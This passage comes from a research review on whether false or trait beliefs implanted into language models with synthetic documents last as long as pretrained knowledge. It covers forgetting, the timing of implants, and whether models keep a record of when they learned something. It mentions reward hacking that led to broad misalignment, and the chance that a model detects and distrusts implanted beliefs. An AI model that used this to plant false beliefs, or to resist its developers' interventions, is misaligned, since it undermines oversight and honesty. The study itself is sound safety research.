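It may also matter when the documents enter training. During mid-training, a model isn't yet an assistant with a settled picture of its own situation, so it is unlikely to treat the documents as suspect. To reject the claim later, the finished assistant would have to recall the documents well enough to reason about their origin, or detect some trace they had left. Slocum and colleagues raise the second possibility because their classifiers could identify most implanted falsehoods from the model's internal activations. It is unknown whether a model could detect such a trace in itself.

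Evidence from frontier models is limited. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes training Google's Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic documents to shape its character before chat fine-tuning. Good traits don't contradict what a model knows, so instilling them wouldn't show that a false fact can survive in the same model. A brief search found no published experiment that implanted false facts in a leading closed model of 2026 and then tried to dislodge them.

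It is just as uncertain how a model's size changes the effect of an implanted belief during later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained on documents that present reward hacking as acceptable came to describe it favourably. The documents were supposed to prevent broad misalignment, but the models still became broadly misaligned once RL had taught them to hack. The researchers limit their conclusion to the scales they tested. A larger model might connect the stated belief to its later behaviour more reliably, but it might also associate cheating with bad character more strongly, which the documents would have to overcome.

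## Are implanted beliefs as durable as knowledge acquired in pretraining?

The cake model learned two baking temperatures, 350°F from ordinary recipes in pretraining and 450°F from synthetic documents afterwards. If the 450°F answer faded faster during later training, that wouldn't show that implanted beliefs are less durable in general, because the 350°F answer is also true and probably appeared in many more places in the training data.

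Slocum and colleagues define belief depth by how closely an implanted fact behaves like one from pretraining, but the two could behave alike right after implantation and still fade at different rates.

### Which facts to compare

A fair comparison would use facts that were equally plausible to the model before it was trained on them. It would also match how often each fact appeared in training, how varied its wording was and how recently it last appeared.

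Matching the number of exposures is hard because some pretrained facts appear far more often than others. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) suggests that a model might see the capital of the United States 1,000 times in one pass through Wikipedia, and a million times in one pass through Common Crawl, a huge web archive. The 40,000 synthetic documents usually used to implant a belief fall between those figures. An implanted belief might therefore last longer than knowledge of a minor politician's birthplace but fade sooner than knowledge of a capital city's name.

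Timing can bias the comparison in either direction. A model sees the implanted claim many times in a short period, usually at the end of training, which gives the claim an early advantage. But models tend to forget new facts fastest soon after learning them. Any pretrained fact that a model can still recall has already lasted through that period, and the comparison leaves out the facts that didn't. Over the next thousand training steps, the older fact would probably look more durable even if the model had stored both in the same way.

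An implanted falsehood also has to compete with the truth. To measure the effect of that competition, researchers could implant a neutral fact alongside the false one, for example the result of an invented referendum that nothing in the training data contradicts. They could also insert a similar neutral fact during pretraining, using the same documents. If R is retention after identical later training, then

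R_pretrained − R_false = (R_pretrained − R_neutral) + (R_neutral − R_false)

The first bracket is the effect of learning a fact in pretraining, and the second is the effect of competing with the truth. Suppose retention is 90% for the pretrained fact, 70% for the implanted neutral fact and 40% for the implanted falsehood. Of the 50-point gap between the pretrained fact and the falsehood, 20 points would come from the stage of training and 30 from competition with the truth. Someone who compared only those two would wrongly attribute the whole gap to implanting.

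Implanting a true fact would show whether related knowledge in the weights helps a new fact last. The fact would have to be obscure, because a model that already knew it well would have little room to improve. Obscure true facts would also help check whether findings about invented facts apply to real ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, chose not to use invented facts because these might behave differently from real ones.

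The control for a pretrained fact is a model pretrained without that fact. Training one is practical if the model is small, or if it is open and researchers can resume its pretraining. None of the studies below makes the full comparison, but several vary one part of it.

### How exposures and wording affect storage

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people and estimated how many bits of knowledge each model stored per parameter. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, the GPT-2 models they tested stored only about 1 bit per parameter.

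Repetition mattered even more when the biographies had to compete with other text. In one experiment, seven eighths of the training tokens were "junk" with no useful facts. The junk cut the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 when each fact was seen 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 when each was seen 1,000 times. Because the junk was mixed in with the biographies, the experiment measured learning under competition, not later forgetting. Still, it suggests that a heavily repeated claim is much more likely to persist in the weights.

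Putting a special token in front of every useful text reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. The tag at the start of each synthetic document might similarly help a model store the implanted claim.

Allen-Zhu and Li also compressed the finished models by rounding their weights. Rounding to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Developers often compress models before releasing them, so it would be worth testing whether implanted beliefs survive compression.

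In an earlier part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied the effect of wording. They gave each of 100,000 invented people six attributes, such as a birth date and an employer, and pretrained a model on the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half the people and tested it on the other half. The table shows the share of correct answers.

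| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five per person in different wording, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording per person, sentences shuffled five ways | 70% |
| Five per person in different wording, shuffled | 96.6% |

The model trained on one biography per person had memorised the text almost perfectly but couldn't use what it had memorised. More training didn't help, and a model more than five times as large still failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

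To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read a person's attributes from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. With a single biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared. The model seemed to have linked the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person. With five shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could read nearly all six attributes before the text mentioned any of them.

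This fits Wen and Zhang's suggestion that edited facts fade partly because they are learned from a single phrasing, which synthetic documents avoid. But a fact that is easy to retrieve isn't necessarily slow to fade. Chang and colleagues measured forgetting curves and found that paraphrasing slowed the loss only modestly.

### Learning new facts late in training

A model might also store a fact less securely because it learned it late. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, tested whether models become worse at learning new facts as pretraining progresses. They took versions of OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters from different points in pretraining and trained each on 205,000 biomedical texts. They inserted passages about invented subjects among these texts, repeating each passage ten times.

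Versions from late in pretraining learned the invented facts less well and lost more of their earlier ability on six general tests of reasoning and knowledge. Versions from about halfway through gave the best overall results, since the earliest ones learned easily but were weaker language models.

The proposed explanation concerns the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that seem to hold much of its factual knowledge. Each of these layers produces its output by adding up many stored "memory vectors" with different weightings. If p_{l,i} is the average share of the weighting in layer l that goes to vector i, then knowledge entropy is

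H = −Σ_l Σ_i p_{l,i} log p_{l,i}

Knowledge entropy is high when a model draws on many vectors and low when it relies on a few. It fell steadily during pretraining. Across the versions tested, knowledge entropy correlated at 0.94 with how well the model learned new facts and at −0.96 with how much the model forgot. Kim and colleagues argue that when few vectors are active, new training keeps changing those same vectors and overwrites what they held.

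Many other things change during pretraining, so these correlations could have other causes. To test whether low entropy was a cause, the researchers amplified the least active half of the vectors in the finished model. This made the model learn more and forget less. But it still did worse than a version from the middle of pretraining with similar entropy, so low entropy is probably only part of the explanation.

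In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies and replaced the people in them at regular intervals. Facts about new people became easier to learn as training went on, rather than harder. Their main model had only 44 million parameters and the biographies always had the same format, so the model may have been getting better at that one task. Learning late in training may therefore be harder mainly when the new material differs from the old.

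Neither experiment measures how long facts learned late in training last. If Kim and colleagues are right about overwriting, a belief implanted in a finished model would be stored in the most heavily used vectors, where the next round of training is most likely to disturb it. That is a plausible reason to expect implanted beliefs to be less durable, but they didn't train the models further to check.

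### Damage to older facts

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model learned in pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, factual questions using ten prompts and sampled many answers. They labelled a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When its accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned all of them, but its accuracy on the held-out questions had fallen.

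The fall was largest when all the training examples were unknown facts. On separate test questions that the original model had always answered correctly, accuracy was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. For a model fine-tuned only on well-known facts, accuracy on the same questions went from 98.7% to 98.4%. So fine-tuning can also make firmly held pretrained knowledge unavailable. The study doesn't distinguish facts the model had lost from facts it still stored but no longer produced.

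A later study, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), separates types of knowledge that earlier experiments had mixed together in training. It also cites evidence that after a model learns new facts, it becomes more likely to give the new answers even in irrelevant contexts. If the same happens with implanted claims, a high belief rate may partly reflect this spillover, which later training might remove without changing the belief itself.

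Zucchet and colleagues saw an even faster loss of knowledge than Gekhman and colleagues did. When they fine-tuned a model on biographies of new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Replaying some of the original biographies reduced how much the model had forgotten by the end, but did not reduce the early collapse. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people caused no such damage.

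Zucchet and colleagues conclude that this loss occurs because new facts corrupt the feed-forward memories that hold the old ones. The model's attention patterns, which control how it moves information from a name to the place where it produces the answer, stayed stable, and the researchers could reproduce the main effects in a toy network with no attention. The loss resembles the sudden one that Zheng and colleagues found, which was mostly a failure to retrieve facts that were still stored. But Zucchet and colleagues measured how well the model completed biographies, so a broken link between questions and facts can't explain their result.

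These results don't show that newer knowledge is more durable, because the model was still training on the new facts while the old ones declined. A durability test needs another stage, in which the model trains on neither set and researchers measure the loss of both. The slow learning that Gekhman and colleagues observed is also weak evidence about forgetting, since they trained their model on each new fact as a single question and answer. Synthetic documents overcome slow learning by repeating the claim thousands of times.

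### Do models keep a record of when they learned something?

If a model could distinguish its recent beliefs from older ones, it might treat an implanted belief differently from knowledge acquired in pretraining. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found that a model can contain the information needed to make this distinction. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B in six stages on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, with different people in each stage. They replaced every name with a random string so that the model couldn't recognise anyone from pretraining.

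Afterwards they asked the model new questions about these people and averaged its internal activations for each stage. The six averages lay in order of training along one direction in activation space. A simple classifier distinguished people in the first stage from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people it hadn't been trained on. The researchers also fine-tuned a model from a two-stage version of the experiment to identify which stage a person came from, and it was right 79.8% of the time for people left out of that fine-tuning.

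The record reflects more than training order. When the researchers trained on an old stage again, its average moved to the most recent position. Training for 15 passes instead of 5 also pushed a stage further in that direction, so heavy exposure can look like recency. The record was still detectable after 30 further passes through all six datasets shuffled together, when every fact was equally recent, but the classifier's accuracy fell to about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence didn't fully account for the signal.

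Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the record persisted because it didn't interfere with the training task, so training didn't push the model to remove it. By the same reasoning, an implanted belief about cakes might survive training on code, which puts little direct pressure on it. But a classifier might still detect when the model learned about a person even if the model could no longer answer questions about that person.

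Implanted beliefs could be less durable if a model learned to use the record to distrust recent additions. The researchers suggest that a model that identified one implanted belief could use the record to find others implanted at the same time. They also suggest that developers might make an implanted belief look older. So far, the model has reported its training stages only after being fine-tuned to do so, and there is no evidence that models use this information on their own.

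It is also unclear whether the record distinguishes implanted beliefs from pretrained ones. All six stages were fine-tuning on simple data, in models with at most 8 billion parameters. A claim implanted with 40,000 documents might look very recent, but so might a famous fact that appeared constantly in pretraining.

A forum post, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, speculates that models could instead recognise synthetic documents because nothing else in the training data refers to what they describe. Commenters point out that the amount of such text varies widely between experiments, from about 20 million tokens in Slocum and colleagues' work to 11 billion in alignment pretraining. A model might detect a pattern at the larger scale that it would miss at the smaller one.

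### Implanting before or after post-training

Implanting a belief before post-training does less damage to the rest of the model than implanting it later. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on OLMo 3 32B in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. This model suits the question because its developers released versions from many stages of training. After mid-training, it splits into two branches: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which reasons first.

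The researchers trained LoRA updates on the animal-welfare documents after mid-training, after instruction tuning, after preference training and at the end of each branch. They added each update to the other versions in its branch. For the final models, the table shows decisiveness (how consistent a model's preferences are) and the reality gap (the difference between the probability a model gives that real things exist and the probability it gives that made-up things exist). Both are on a scale of 100.

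| Final model | Measure | No update | Update learned before instruction tuning | Updates learned later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Decisiveness | 61.3 | 63.4 | 31.9–44.2 |
| Instruct | Reality gap | 72.1 | 69.5 | 41.8–48.7 |
| Think | Decisiveness | 33.2 | 35.3 | 18.0–21.6 |
| Think | Reality gap | 34.8 | 32.0 | 18.1–20.3 |

Only the update learned before instruction tuning left unrelated beliefs and preferences largely intact. Moving an update from one post-trained version to another didn't help, so the benefit comes from learning the update before post-training, not from transferring it. The low starting scores on the Think branch may reflect a problem with the question format, and the researchers rely only on comparisons within each row.

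The early update also had a weaker effect on behaviour. The final Instruct model scored 42.4 out of 100 for the intended concern for animals with the early update, compared with 57.0 with an update trained directly on that model. The early update may have done less damage simply because it changed the model less.

A separate experiment makes that explanation less likely. The researchers implanted five false claims from *Negation Neglect* in Qwen3-14B, stopping direct training early so that both methods produced about the same belief rate (84% for direct training and 82% for grafting). Decisiveness fell from 65.3 in the original model to 33.1 after direct training and 60.1 after grafting. The average score on tests of ability and tool use fell from 78.9 to 66.3 after direct training and 78.1 after grafting. In their own mid-training run on the same model, the version given the animal-welfare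 documents before post-training scored 92% on school mathematics, compared with 3% for a version given them afterwards.

None of this shows that a belief implanted earlier lasts longer. The researchers added the same early update to versions of the model from successive stages, so each point on a plot of the results is a fresh implant, even though the plot can look like one belief surviving stage after stage. The update was not present during the post-training that produced the finished model, so that training could not have weakened the implanted belief.

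An implanted belief can also last in a damaged model. The directly trained Qwen and Llama models lost about half of their decisiveness, but their belief in the documents' invented entities survived later preference training almost unchanged. Damage may still make a belief less durable indirectly, because a developer who notices that a model has become incoherent will probably retrain it, which could weaken the belief as well.

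### Comparing the evidence challenge by challenge

The search experiment by Slocum and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. Search results overrode implanted and pretrained knowledge about equally often for most classes of claim. In the remaining rows of the table below, the evidence for the two kinds of knowledge comes from different facts, models and amounts of training. Entries marked "tested" are based on direct measurements of the effect, and those marked "inferred" rely on related experiments.

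| Challenge | Implanted belief | Pretrained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated training | **Inferred.** Probably fades fastest at first, and more slowly than facts seen only a few times | **Tested.** Long training on new facts can make even well-known facts unavailable, though some of them remain stored |
| Training on contradicting documents | **Unknown**, including how many true documents a correction would need | **Tested.** A few thousand false documents often change the model's answers, although the true fact may remain in the weights |
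| Evidence in context | **Tested.** A full account of the truth, presented as a search result, changes many answers | **Tested.** A full false account has a similar effect for most classes of claim |
| Longer reasoning | **Tested**, in one model and up to about 1,200 tokens, with no consistent loss of belief | **Inferred.** Probably holds, because reasoning models seldom change an answer once they have reached it |
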